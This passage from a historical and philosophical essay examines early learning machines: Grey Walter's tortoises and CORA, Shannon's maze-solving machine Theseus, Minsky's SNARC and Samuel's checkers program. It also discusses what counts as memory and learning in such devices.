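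The hutch, which contained a 20-watt lamp and a charger, was supposed to show the tortoise looking after itself. If the tortoise reached the door with a fresh battery, the lamp would repel it. As the battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, relay 1 would no longer respond to the lamp, and the tortoise would go in. The charger would hold it until the battery was full, and the lamp would then drive it out.

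The tortoise stops when its battery is flat, which is something like a fatal limit that the homeostat lacks. The recharging cycle would have kept the tortoise from reaching that limit, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Tortoises certainly entered the hutch, although somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the BBC film in which it heads straight there. Walter admitted that most tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but no charger.

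*Grey Walter's Tortoises* reports that nobody saw the restored tortoise return to its hutch on a low battery or got the replicas to do it, and suggests that the relays and the lighting may just need fine adjustment. K. H. Fletcher explained the return differently in 1951, saying that a weak battery could no longer turn the steering motor. Either a loss of amplification or a loss of motor power would send the tortoise into the hutch, and an observer could tell which had happened only by looking at relay 1. The tortoise's "hunger" is a fault that happens to have a useful result, since the tortoise does not measure its battery in either case.

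### The tortoise at the mirror

Walter fitted a headlamp to show what the motors were doing. It goes out when relay 2 closes, which happens when enough light reaches the photocell to stop the steering. In front of a mirror, the headlamp's reflection can close relay 2. The lamp then goes out, the reflection disappears, relay 2 opens and the lamp comes on again.

Walter reported that this made the tortoise flicker and jig in a distinctive way. In 1950 he wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition". Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes a later, more cautious version, in which the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness".

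This can be read as a claim about tortoises or as a warning to biologists. The circuit shows that the claim about tortoises is wrong. Suppose an experimenter points a torch at the tortoise, switching the torch off whenever the steering stops and on again whenever the steering starts. The tortoise's lamp would flicker as it does at the mirror, but there would be no reflection to recognise. The circuit responds to any light that goes out when the tortoise responds to it, and cannot distinguish the tortoise's own lamp from the torch.

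Typed notes from Walter's institute, which Holland thinks Walter wrote or at least approved, suggest that self-recognition may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the surroundings. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the tortoise affects the light it receives without registering that the effect is its own. In a more demanding test, Gordon Gallup later examined whether chimpanzees could use a mirror to find out about themselves, which a tortoise can't do. He put a spot of dye on an animal's face while it was unconscious and watched whether it used a mirror to find the spot.

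As a warning to biologists, the remark is sound. It shows how little mechanism can lie behind behaviour that looks like self-recognition.

There is also some doubt about what the tortoise did. In the surviving photograph of Elsie at a mirror, the brightest light is the candle on her back, which does not go out when she responds to it. Her path alternates regularly between approach and withdrawal, unlike the irregular dance in Walter's published drawing. Holland thinks she was approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the glass and backing off. Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, also explains the dance by touch, but says the headlamp attracted the tortoise. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba’s Ancestor* attributes the retreat to the reflection becoming too bright. A trial with the headlamp covered would have distinguished these explanations, since Walter's flicker depends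 on the lamp and the approach to a reflected candle does not.

### CORA

None of this is learning, because a tortoise that has bumped into a chair a hundred times will bump into it again. In 1950 Walter designed CORA (Conditioned Reflex Analogue), a circuit that could change with experience. He had worked with some of Pavlov's students at Cambridge and briefly met Pavlov. A tortoise with this circuit and a microphone would be *Machina docilis*, the teachable machine, which he described in the Scientific American article *A Machine that Learns* (1951) and in *The Living Brain* (1953).

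Light makes a tortoise approach, and at first a whistle has no effect. If the whistle has come just before the light often enough, it alone should make the tortoise approach. Hull and Baernstein's circuit of 1929 had already made one stimulus take over the effect of another. Walter's circuit also had to handle the order of the two signals, accidental coincidences and forgetting.

The circuit first has to detect that the whistle and the light belong together, although the whistle may stop before the light comes on. It therefore prolongs the whistle's signal and shortens the light's signal to a brief pulse when the light appears. The two signals overlap if the whistle came shortly before the light, but not if the light came first, because its pulse is over by the time the whistle starts.

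Each overlap then adds to a stored charge. If the charge slowly leaks away, a single accidental coincidence has no lasting effect, and the spacing of the lessons matters. Suppose that each overlap adds 1 unit, that a fraction r of the charge remains when the next one comes, and that learning requires 8 units. (These numbers are only for illustration.) After n pairings the charge is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

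If 95 per cent of the charge remains from one pairing to the next, the charge passes 8 at the tenth pairing. If the trainer waits twice as long between pairings, about 90 per cent remains, and passing 8 takes fifteen pairings. If the trainer waits three times as long, about 86 per cent remains and the charge can never exceed 7.01, so the machine never learns.

When the charge reaches its threshold, it starts an electrical oscillation, which serves as the memory. While the oscillation lasts, the whistle has the same effect as the light. The oscillation and the learned response gradually die away unless further pairings renew them. Boden compares this with Pavlov's dogs, which also needed occasional reinforcement.

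IEEE Spectrum reports that learning often took 10 to 20 pairings of the whistle and the light, and that the machine lost the response if the operator kept whistling without the light. The magazine gives no decay time, so it is unclear whether the machine kept the response for minutes or hours.

Walter thought that a circuit that responds to part of an association as if the whole were present does essentially what a brain does when it recognises a pattern. This overstates what CORA did, because the designer had already separated the whistle from every other sound and given it its own channel, which is much of the work of recognising a pattern.

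### What would show that it had learned

A tortoise that comes to a whistle after twenty lessons may have learned to, but there are other possible explanations. A psychologist would first want a baseline, a record of what the tortoise did at the whistle before training, because it might have turned toward the trainer anyway. The psychologist would then compare paired trials with unpaired ones, in which a tortoise gets the same number of whistles and light flashes but at unrelated times. Animals sometimes react more strongly to everything after repeated stimulation, and only the unpaired trials can show whether the pairing made the difference. Finally, the psychologist would run extinction trials, repeating the whistle without the light, and the response should fade.

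In *Discussions on Child Development*, Walter described training a moving tortoise that had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. He blew a police whistle and kicked the tortoise, and after about a dozen repetitions he took the stool away. When he blew the whistle, the tortoise dodged as if the stool were still there.

Walter describes paired trials followed by a test. He gives no baseline for the whistle, and one dodge is weak evidence of learning because the machine travels in loops and seldom takes the same path twice. Chapman Pincher, a newspaper science writer who saw a tortoise called Cora at a conference in Paris in January 1951, provides a rough baseline. He wrote that it did not respond to the whistle at first but did after 20 pairings with a torch. IEEE Spectrum's summary of the 1951 article reports the extinction. None of these accounts mentions unpaired trials.

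A machine needs them too. Psychologists have to infer from behaviour what goes on in a dog, whereas anyone can see from CORA's circuit diagram that only pairings should build up the charge. But the diagram cannot show what a particular tortoise did on a particular occasion, with its microphone picking up noise from its own motors. Walter had trouble making the whistle heard above the motors, and the driving motor speeds up whenever the tortoise finds a light. Some of what reached the circuit as sound could therefore have been noise from the tortoise's own response to the light.

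Showing extinction requires a further control. In Pavlov's dogs, the response fades because the sound is repeated without food, and it partly returns after a rest. A memory that decays with time would also fade in silence. To tell these apart, Walter would have had to train the tortoise twice, then whistle without the light after one course of training and leave it in silence for the same time after the other.

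Walter tried to teach the tortoise to tell two signals apart, which would have been a good control if it had worked. An English police whistle has two notes, and he added two tuned circuits so that one note would mean an obstacle and the other food. According to *Discussions on Child Development*, the trouble started when he sounded both notes together. The tortoise went off into the dark side of the room and circled there for five minutes "in a sort of sulk". According to a 1972 article, the food note made it dodge and dither because it could not distinguish the notes well enough. Walter called the result a neurosis and listed the cures as rest, switching the machine off and on, and surgery, meaning cutting out the circuit. The comparison with anxious patients attracted attention, but the plainer conclusion from the 1972 account is that the tortoise failed the discrimination test.

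Even perfect controls would establish only one kind of learning. CORA links two signals because they arrive together, whether or not the tortoise's response does any good. After the stool had gone, dodging at the whistle served no purpose, but that did not weaken the habit. The homeostat cannot link two signals, but it does drop a way of responding that has bad results. Perry's dog, which stops coming once coming no longer brings a walk, is therefore closer to the homeostat than to CORA.

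### The box and the moving tortoise

The Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953* records that Warren built the surviving CORA, a box measuring 330 by 230 by 310 millimetres, in about 1953. Walter recommended a wheelbase of about six inches (150 millimetres) for a tortoise, so this box could hardly have fitted on one.

Boden concludes that CORA worked only as a static box on the bench and that Walter never built it into a mobile tortoise. But she adds that he connected it to the circuitry of a moving tortoise, so he could presumably demonstrate learning in action.

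The size of the surviving box does not rule out an earlier, smaller circuit. *The Living Brain* printed two diagrams, one for a tortoise and one for the bench model. Walter's notes of about 1960 say that *Machina speculatrix* cannot learn from experience, "though another similar model can". Two years before Warren built the box, Pincher described a red and black machine on a tricycle undercarriage. Pincher was easily impressed, and decided in Paris that robots could already think, but Holland considers the technical details in his 1949 article on Elmer and Elsie accurate. Walter also showed long-exposure photographs of a tortoise's track with the stool in place and then without it.

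A learning tortoise therefore probably ran for a short time around 1951. If Walter made it by converting Elmer or Elsie, that would also explain why no such machine survives, since nobody saw either of them after that year. How well it learned is less certain, because Walter's descriptions of the simpler tortoises sometimes claimed more than his photographs show, and the learning tortoise has fewer records and no working replica.

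In 1963 Cautela and Mikaelian described their own conditionable machine in *A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned*. They knew from a book on minds and machines that an earlier machine had learned to respond to a whistle paired with a light, but complained that the book did not describe that machine. The book's bibliography did list *The Living Brain*, which had printed the circuit in 1953.

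## Shannon's maze machine: what counts as memory

The maze machine that Claude Shannon built at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1950 kept its record in pairs of relays, whereas CORA held what it had learned as an oscillation that died away. Anyone who knew the wiring could take off the cover of Shannon's machine and read the record, so people can agree on what was inside it even if they disagree about whether it had a memory.

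Shannon demonstrated the machine at the eighth Macy conference in 1951, a year before Ashby spoke at one. Sugimoto's *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* (2010) describes the machine using the record of that session and an undated typescript in Shannon's papers.

### A finger with two rules

The maze is a five-by-five grid of squares, and the operator can place wire barriers between them as long as each square keeps at least one open side. A metal finger moves from the centre of one square to the next. One motor drives it east and west, and another drives it north and south. When the finger touches a barrier, it closes a circuit and the motors return it to the centre of its square. The goal is a round piece of metal that the operator can pin into any square. When the finger touches the goal, the motors stop, a lamp lights and a bell rings.

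About 75 relays control the machine. Fifty of them are the memory, two for each square, and together they hold 50 binary digits. Each pair records the direction in which the finger last left its square, and a new exit overwrites the old one. Two relays with two positions each have four combinations, enough to store north, east, south or west.

While the finger is searching for the goal, it follows an exploration rule. On entering a square, it turns 90° anticlockwise from the recorded direction and tries to leave that way. If it meets a barrier, it returns to the centre and turns another 90°. The first time round, it skips the side it came in by. Sugimoto gives the example of a finger that last left a square to the east and now enters it from the south. It tries north, then west, skips south and tries east. If all three are blocked, it goes round again and leaves by the south.

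Shannon added the skipping during development. Before that, the finger often went back over the whole maze before trying one new square, and solving the maze took about three times as long. With skipping, a solution took 100 to 200 moves, and fewer than 1,000 in the worst case.

Under this rule, the finger always finds the goal if it can reach it. Suppose the finger kept moving forever and visited one square again and again, but never entered a particular square next to it. Each visit turns the recorded direction further round, so within four visits the finger would try the side that leads to the unvisited square. It would not skip that side, because it had never come in that way. The same argument applies to that square's neighbours, and so on through the maze.

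When the finger touches the goal, a relay locks and switches the machine to a different rule. If the operator then moves the finger elsewhere, it leaves each square in the recorded direction, without turning.

### A small maze by hand

A start square, a junction and a dead end lie in a row from west to east. The goal is north of the junction, and barriers close every other side. Suppose all the relays happen to be set to north when the machine is switched on, and the finger has no side to skip in the start square.

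| Square | Record on arrival | What the finger does | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | north | hits barriers to the west and south, leaves east | east |
| Junction | north | skips west, hits a barrier to the south, leaves east | east |
| Dead end | north | skips west, hits barriers to the south, east and north, leaves west | west |
| Junction | east | leaves north and reaches the goal | north |

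The first run takes four moves and six collisions. If the operator puts the finger back at the start, it goes east and then north, in two moves with no collisions.

The route no longer includes the dead end, though no part of the machine identified it as one. To get out, the finger had to pass through the junction again, and when it left the second time, "north" replaced "east". The same happens with a circular path, because the finger must eventually leave the circle, and the relays keep only the direction of its last exit.

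This works in any maze. The direction recorded for a square is the one in which the finger last left it, so it leads either to the goal or to a square that the finger left for the last time on a later move. In the small maze, the finger left the start for the last time on move 1, the dead end on move 3 and the junction on move 4. A path that follows the records can therefore never return to the same square, and it leads to the goal from any square that the finger has visited.

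The directions stored in the relays don't necessarily give the shortest route to the goal, although Sugimoto writes that each square ends up with the direction of the shortest path. If a maze has one route of two moves and another of four, the exploration rule may send the finger along the longer one. The motors stop when the finger reaches the goal, and the longer route stays in the relays because the machine never searches for a shorter one.

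### The altered maze

Shannon then moved the maze's barriers. In the old solution, the finger went from square A to B to C and on to the goal. Now, at C, it had to turn aside to a square D, which led back to A.

This can happen when the four squares form a block, with A at the south-west, B at the south-east, C at the north-east and D at the north-west. The old records point east at A and north at B and C. Now a barrier closes the north side of C. The finger hits it, turns anticlockwise and goes west to D. If the record at D points south, the finger goes back to A, where the relays still hold "east". Nothing in these records stops it from repeating the loop, and after the first lap it no longer touches a barrier.

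The physiologist Ralph Gerard called this a neurosis, as Walter had said of his sulking tortoise. Shannon had included a counter to end the loop. It starts when the finger sets off under the goal rule, and at the twenty-fourth count it switches the machine back to exploration. Each lap of A, B, C and D takes four moves, so the finger goes round about six times. In a maze of 25 squares, a route that never repeats a square has at most 24 moves, so by the twenty-fourth count the stored solution has almost certainly failed.

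Exploration breaks the circle because the finger no longer repeats its last exit. At A, where the recorded direction is east, it tries the other sides before going east again. If any square in the circle has another way out, the finger finds it.

The statistician Leonard Savage asked whether the machine recognised that something was wrong with it or only that it had been going for too long. The answer was the latter. Shannon's machine still does more than the thermostat with the dead furnace, because it responds to a lack of success, though it cannot identify the cause.

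The logician Walter Pitts, who was in the audience, asked whether the machine chose its directions at random. Shannon said that it had no random element. He had considered one, but a fixed rule was easier to build. Two runs that begin with the same maze, finger position and relay settings will therefore be identical.

Shannon also explained that the relays lost everything they had stored when he turned the power off. A pair of relays is always in one of four combinations, so when the power came back, each pair held a direction, but a meaningless one.

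When asked what would happen without a goal, Shannon replied that the finger would go on searching every square. Until the finger touches the goal, it gets signals from the barriers and none from the goal, so it searches the same way whether or not the goal is there. The missing-goal problem therefore does not affect this machine. The 1943 account fits the exploring finger badly, because in that account signals from the goal direct the behaviour.

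### From finger to mouse

A later version called Theseus, which became famous, had a wooden mouse in place of the finger. A Bell Laboratories article, which the website Cybernetic Zoo reprints in *1952*, describes the mouse as a two-inch bar magnet with three wheels and copper whiskers. The mouse has no motor, so an electromagnet under the metal floor moves to the spot beneath it, then pulls it along and turns it. When the whiskers touch an aluminium fence, a current passes through them to the floor, and the electromagnet backs away. Forty relays control the movements and another 50 form the memory, so it still records 25 directions.

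The Bell article credits the mouse with solving more than a million million mazes. The fences fit into 40 slots, each of which can be filled or empty, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.1 million million, including some that wall off the goal. The mouse took a minute or two to find the goal and then 12 to 15 seconds to return to it. It learned each maze separately. Its two rules gave it no way to solve its hundredth maze faster than its first, and records from earlier mazes could at most change its route.

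According to the article, Theseus also kept the parts of a path that were unchanged after someone moved the fences. But at the Macy conference, Shannon said that once the finger went back to exploring, it could no longer use what it had learned. Both can be true, depending on the length of the detour. If a new fence forces only a short detour, the mouse stays under the goal rule and follows the old records again on the other side. If the detour is long enough to use up the count, exploration takes over and tries the recorded direction last, so old records that are still correct slow the mouse down.

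Bell Laboratories presented this work as telephone research. The article gives better telephone service as the reason for building the mouse, and Sugimoto found the same explanation in AT&T's house magazine and in a 1953 article in *Computers and Automation*. This explanation was more than a pretext, since a telephone exchange also stores information in relays, and Shannon had written an unpublished paper in 1949 on how much memory an exchange needs. His typescript on the maze machine emphasised the memory circuit, and he put more weight on trial and error only later.

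In 1951 Hendrik Bode, who directed the company's mathematics department, wrote an internal charter for a committee on digital computers. He argued that engineers should think of computers in terms of logic as well as arithmetic, and used the maze machine as an example of a circuit that a few logical rules control completely. But Sugimoto found no public link between the machine and computing until 1975, when a history published by Bell Laboratories credited the machine with turning researchers' attention to what computers could do besides calculation.

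Sugimoto's explanation is partly legal. The US government brought an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1949, and the 1956 settlement kept the company out of the computer business. The settlement came too late to explain the articles of 1952 and 1953, but the suit was already pending, and the laboratories mainly funded work on communication. Later writers went further than the 1975 history. In 2007, MIT News called Theseus the first learning device of its kind, overlooking Thomas Ross's maze machine of the 1930s.

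### A state that lasts

On the simplest criterion, a system has a memory if an earlier event leaves a lasting state in it and that state affects what it does later. The maze machine easily meets this criterion. In the small maze, the last exit from the junction sets two relays, and those relays later send the finger north. An experimenter can check the relays' role by changing them by hand. If they are set to east, the finger goes into the dead end, returns to the junction, and repeats this loop until the count runs out.

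This criterion is very easy to satisfy. McCarthy's thermostat may have the furnace on or off when the room is at 20 °C, depending on which of its two limits the room reached last. By this criterion, the thermostat has a memory of one bit. Perhaps that is right, since the criterion doesn't require a large memory.

Squares that the finger has never visited are more of a problem, because their relays also hold a direction, which steers the finger in the same way if the operator places the finger there. The pair of relays looks the same whether it records an exit or is still in the setting it had when the power came on. Both are lasting states that affect behaviour, but only the first is a memory of an exit. They differ only in how the relays came to be set, so the criterion for memory has to include some history.

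### Ashby's two observers

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagined a calculator that is about to produce a 1 or a 2, depending on how someone magnetised a spot on its tape ten minutes ago. As with the homeostat's hidden switches, two observers can disagree about whether the machine's history matters because they see different parts of it. An observer who can see the tape doesn't need to refer to the past, but one who can't see it has to know whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes ago, and so insists that the machine has a memory.

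Ashby told a similar story about a friend's dog, which ran to a corner and cringed when a car passed. The friend explained that a car had run the dog over six months before. Ashby concluded that memory is "a relation between a system and an observer", and that observers invoke it when they cannot observe part of the system.

Shannon's demonstration gave the same viewer two ways to predict the mouse's second run. According to Vice's *Watch This 1950s Mechanical Mouse Memorize a Maze in Minutes*, Shannon lifts up the maze in a Bell Laboratories film to show the relay circuits. Before that, a viewer can predict the second run only by remembering the first, but afterwards a viewer who can read the relays can predict it without having seen the first run.

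Ashby was right about prediction, and his point applies to the maze machine because the machine has no random element. He also had good reason to warn against looking for the dog's memory as if it were a patch of black hair.

But although lifting the maze changes what the viewer needs to know, the mouse will run straight to the goal whether or not anyone is looking at the relays. If memory depended on the observer's ignorance, a physiologist who could observe everything in the dog's brain would have to say that the dog had no memory of the accident, even though it still cringed at cars.

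Cutting the power shows that a past run affects the machine only through the traces it leaves in the relays. Suppose an observer has watched a whole run and expects the finger to go directly to the goal. During the night, someone turns the machine off and on again. The run's history has not changed, but the prediction fails because the relays no longer hold any trace of it. Ashby could reply that the observer should have taken the power cut into account as another past event. That is true, but the power cut matters only because of what it did to the relays. His own general statement of the argument begins with earlier events that leave lasting traces, and those traces do not depend on who can see them. He called memory in the brain "only partly objective", which is fairer than his broader claim.

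His example also does not show an asymmetry in the maze machine. The magnetised spot shows exactly what the operator did, so either observer could work out what the other knows. In the maze machine, a person who knows the run can work out the relay settings, but the settings are not enough to work out the run. If the run in the small maze had begun in the dead end, with the relays again at north, the finger would have gone to the start, back to the dead end and then to the goal. That run takes six moves instead of four but leaves the same records.

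### Remembering the way and remembering the run

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher wanted to know what distinguishes remembering an event from merely being able to describe it. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) sets out the conditions from Martin and Deutscher's 1966 paper "Remembering". To remember something, a person must represent it with reasonable accuracy and, if it was a public event, must have observed it. The experience must also have produced a state, or a series of states, that finally helps to produce the representation.

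Martin and Deutscher added clauses to exclude odd causal chains. In one of their cases, Kent tells Gray about an accident he was in. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him the story back. Kent can now describe the first accident partly because he experienced it, but he doesn't remember it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the experience to leave a trace that is "a structural analogue" of what the person remembers.

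The maze machine has a case like Kent's. Suppose an engineer copies the 50 digits by hand from a machine that has solved a maze into a second machine with the same maze. The second machine's finger goes straight to the goal, and an observer who could not see the relays might well infer that it had explored the maze. But the finger had never been in the maze before, so on the causal account the machine remembers nothing about exploring it, even though it has the right stored state. This is the account's advantage over a criterion that requires only a lasting state.

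The first machine meets the causal condition very clearly, since the exit sets the relays and the relays direct the later turn. *Beyond the causal theory?* (2018) reports that the causal account became the dominant one in the philosophy of memory, but that the memory traces it relies on may not fit current findings in memory science. That doubt doesn't apply to Shannon's relays, because they can be physically identified.

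It is harder to say that the machine represents the past. "North" at the junction corresponds to something that happened, but under the goal rule it works only as an instruction to go north. During exploration, the same two relays that store "north" make the finger turn away from north first. Two different runs can also leave the same records, so the relays do not represent the run as a whole.

*Memory* (Deutscher, 2017) describes a view that allows for partial memory, in which we remember an event only to the extent that we retain a structural analogue of some aspect of it. The machine retains one aspect, the last exit from each square. At the Macy conference, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch compared the machine to a man who knows a town well enough to get from any place to any other, but does not always remember how he went.

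Shannon's machine remembers the way to the goal but not its run through the maze. People can remember both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ordinary word "memory" covers several related concepts, including habit, skill and remembering personal experience. The machine is evidence that a system can have one of these without the others.

### The memory under the floor

Shannon's mouse, Theseus, was a magnet on wheels, and the relays that served as its memory were under the maze floor. Press accounts nevertheless credited the mouse with intelligence. In 1952 Time's *Mouse with a Memory* called it cleverer than the Greek hero Theseus, who had needed a ball of string. *Popular Science* told its readers that "This mouse is smarter than you are", according to MIT Technology Review.

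Whether a record counts as part of someone's memory does not depend on whether it is inside their body. Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures that each receive a metal box at birth and carry it around. They can remember nothing without the box, but when connected to it they remember as people do, without having to ask it questions. Martin and Deutscher accepted this as remembering, but not the case of a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. The formulae are in his own skin, but he remembers only what he wrote there, not what he read in the book.

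On this view the relays could belong to the mouse even though they are not inside it. They are part of the circuit that moves the mouse, so nothing consults them as the student consults his palm. But two simple exchanges count against this, because they show that what the machine has learned stays with the table. If someone replaces the mouse with an identical one that has never been in the maze, the new mouse runs straight to the goal. If someone puts the old mouse on another table with the same arrangement of fences, it has to explore.

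The creature with the box also remains a creature when it loses the box. It forgets everything, but it can presumably still walk about and see. The mouse can't move at all away from its table, so it is better to count it as part of the machine, like the finger it replaced. The finger did the same job, and nobody seems to have thought it had a memory. The Linda Hall Library rightly says that the bank of relays did the learning.

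### SNARC

In the summer of 1951 Marvin Minsky, a graduate student in mathematics, and his fellow student Dean Edmonds built a machine that learned mazes without storing a direction for each square. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It had 40 artificial nerve cells and was about the size of a grand piano. Minsky told Web of Stories that they had copied the maze from Shannon but connected the cells at random.

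Each cell receives a signal and passes it on with a probability from 0 to 1, set by a knob like a volume control. If the signal gets through, a capacitor stores a charge that leaks away within a few seconds. When the operator likes what the machine has done, he presses a button and a motor pulls a chain past all 40 knobs. A clutch connects the chain only to the knobs of cells that still have a charge, and the more recently a cell has fired, the further its knob turns. The Scientist adds that an outside circuit could also give the reward.

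Suppose a signal must get through three cells to take the right path, and each cell passes it on half the time. The chance of success is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If rewards raise each probability to 0.8, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The machine has improved but still fails on nearly half its runs. By contrast, after Shannon's finger first succeeds, its next run is perfect.

The knobs also handle dead ends differently from Shannon's machine. Suppose the charge halves every two seconds and each knob turns in proportion to the charge left. A cell that fired one second before the reward turns its knob four times as far as one that fired five seconds before. If the signal wandered into a dead end just before it reached the goal, the cells that sent it there get more credit than those that sent it the right way at the beginning. Only many rewarded runs can correct this, because useful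 cells fire on most of them and useless ones on only a few. In Shannon's machine, a single later exit removes the dead end from the record.

SNARC's knobs are an early form of weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that training sets. Their positions are a lasting state that affects later behaviour. Since a knob stays where the motor leaves it, that state should survive a power cut that would erase Shannon's relays. But nobody could read a map of the maze from the knobs. Each one holds the combined effect of all the rewards that reached it, so it keeps no record of any single run. A knob is therefore a poor candidate for a structural analogue of any past event, though the machine had certainly changed with experience.

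It is uncertain how well the machine learned. The Scientist reports that the "rats", as the students called the signals moving through the network, made fewer wrong turns with practice. It adds that it is unclear how the students followed the rats, though they may have watched an arrangement of lights. Minsky remembered that the machine learned slowly and could not learn some things.

After a few experiments Minsky decided that the theory behind it was not good enough. According to The Scientist, he thought such networks lacked a sense of expectation, which Perry had also found missing in the thermostat. In another part of the Web of Stories interview, Minsky recalled that he then wrote his doctoral thesis on machines that would predict what was going to happen.

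## Samuel's checkers program: improvement beyond the programmer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark became the standard objection to claims that machines could learn. Shannon's maze machine doesn't answer this objection, because anyone who knew the machine's two rules could have worked out its route by hand. A machine that learns from experience to do something its builder can't would be a better answer.

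### Turing's reply and Ashby's argument

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence of machines that could learn, and that her words did not rule them out. He then considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

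This reply is only half convincing. A sum on paper can also surprise someone who has been careless, and nobody would credit the paper with originality. Turing made a stronger proposal at the end of the article, which was to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. The machine would still follow its designer's rules, but some of them would be for changing the others.

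Ashby took up a similar question in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952). According to an old principle, an effect can't contain more than its cause, so a machine should never play better than its designer. Ashby answered that instead of supplying good moves, the designer can supply random variation and a test that rejects whatever fails, as in the homeostat. The argument shows that a machine could outplay its designer, but not that the search would end in a reasonable time, and Ashby's own calculations suggest that it often wouldn't.

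A machine can also outplay its designer without learning anything. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a chess computer might well defeat the designer of its program. It could do so just by calculating more moves ahead than he can. A win over the designer is therefore evidence of learning only if the program played worse before.

### How the program chose a move

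Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television in 1956. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* reports that IBM's president predicted a demonstration of the first program would raise the company's stock by 15 points, and it did.

Samuel (1959) claimed in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. It needed the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. The programmer didn't have to specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

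Samuel estimated that exploring every possible line of play would take about 10²¹ centuries, so his program looked only a few moves ahead, usually three, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Then it worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score and the opponent the lowest. If one move allows replies that score +7 and −3, and another allows +2 and +1, the program plays the second, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply that scores −3.

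The most important feature in the sum was the difference in pieces, and Samuel fixed its weight himself. If the weight had the opposite sign, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at losing its pieces. Learning could therefore change how well the program pursued its goal, but not the goal itself.

### Learning by rote

In Samuel's first method, rote learning, the program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had found by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended at a saved position whose score already took account of three further moves, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then save the new score and use it in later searches.

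The program needed a sense of direction to finish games. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so once the program had stored them all, it could move from one winning position to another without ending the game. Samuel made each score shrink slightly with every move of look-ahead, so that quick wins scored higher than slow ones and slow losses scored higher than quick ones.

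Samuel also made the program forget positions it rarely used. Each saved position had an age, which went up by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position. When the age reached a limit, the program deleted the position. Samuel took this idea from the weaknesses of human memory.

By 1959 the memory tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

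### Adjusting the weights

His second method, generalisation, changed the weights in the scoring formula instead of storing positions. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached a point where no small change to the weights would help.

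Alpha had no outside source for the true value of a position, so Samuel relied on the fact that a score found by looking ahead is usually better than a score for the position as it stands. For example, a capture that is only a threat now will show up in the piece count two moves later. Alpha subtracted the score it had given the position at its previous move from the score it now found by looking ahead, and Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low.

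Suppose there are only two adjustable features, mobility and control of the centre, with weights of 8 and 4. (The numbers in this example are only for illustration.) Alpha is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 1 in the centre, so its score is

8 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 12

After each side has moved, looking ahead gives a score of 20, so delta is +8. The earlier score was too low, so mobility, which had raised it, should have had more weight, and the centre, which had lowered it, should have had less.

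Samuel's program did not apply these corrections directly. For each feature it kept a running average, from −1 to 1, of how well the sign of the feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. Suppose that the averages so far are 0.30 for mobility and 0.24 for the centre, and that a new case counts for one-sixteenth. Mobility agrees with delta this time and the centre disagrees:

mobility: 0.30 + (1 − 0.30)/16 = 0.344

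centre: 0.24 + (−1 − 0.24)/16 = 0.163

The feature with the largest average gets the maximum weight, here 8. The other feature gets half that weight if the largest average is up to twice its own, and a quarter if the largest is two to three times its own. The ratio has risen from 1.25 to 2.1, so the weight of the centre falls from 4 to 2. The old position now scores 14, which is closer to 20.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), which also uses checkers as an example, gives a simpler rule, which changes each weight by a small constant times the error times the value of its feature. With a constant of 0.1, the weight for mobility rises from 8 to 9.6 and the weight for the centre falls from 4 to 3.2, so the score becomes 16.

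Learning of this kind has a loophole. A program that scored every position by counting the squares on the board would always have a delta of zero but would never play any better. Samuel saw this and kept the piece count in the formula to prevent it.

Alpha at first compared its new score with one it had calculated before its latest change of weights, and the weights began to oscillate. Samuel likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in a feedback loop, a problem Wiener and Bigelow would have recognised. He fixed it by having the program recalculate the old score with the new weights.

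### How much it improved

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha lost four of the first seven and played extremely badly. It won 11 of the next 14 but lost five of the last seven. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program in games 15 to 21 found it tricky but beatable. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player.

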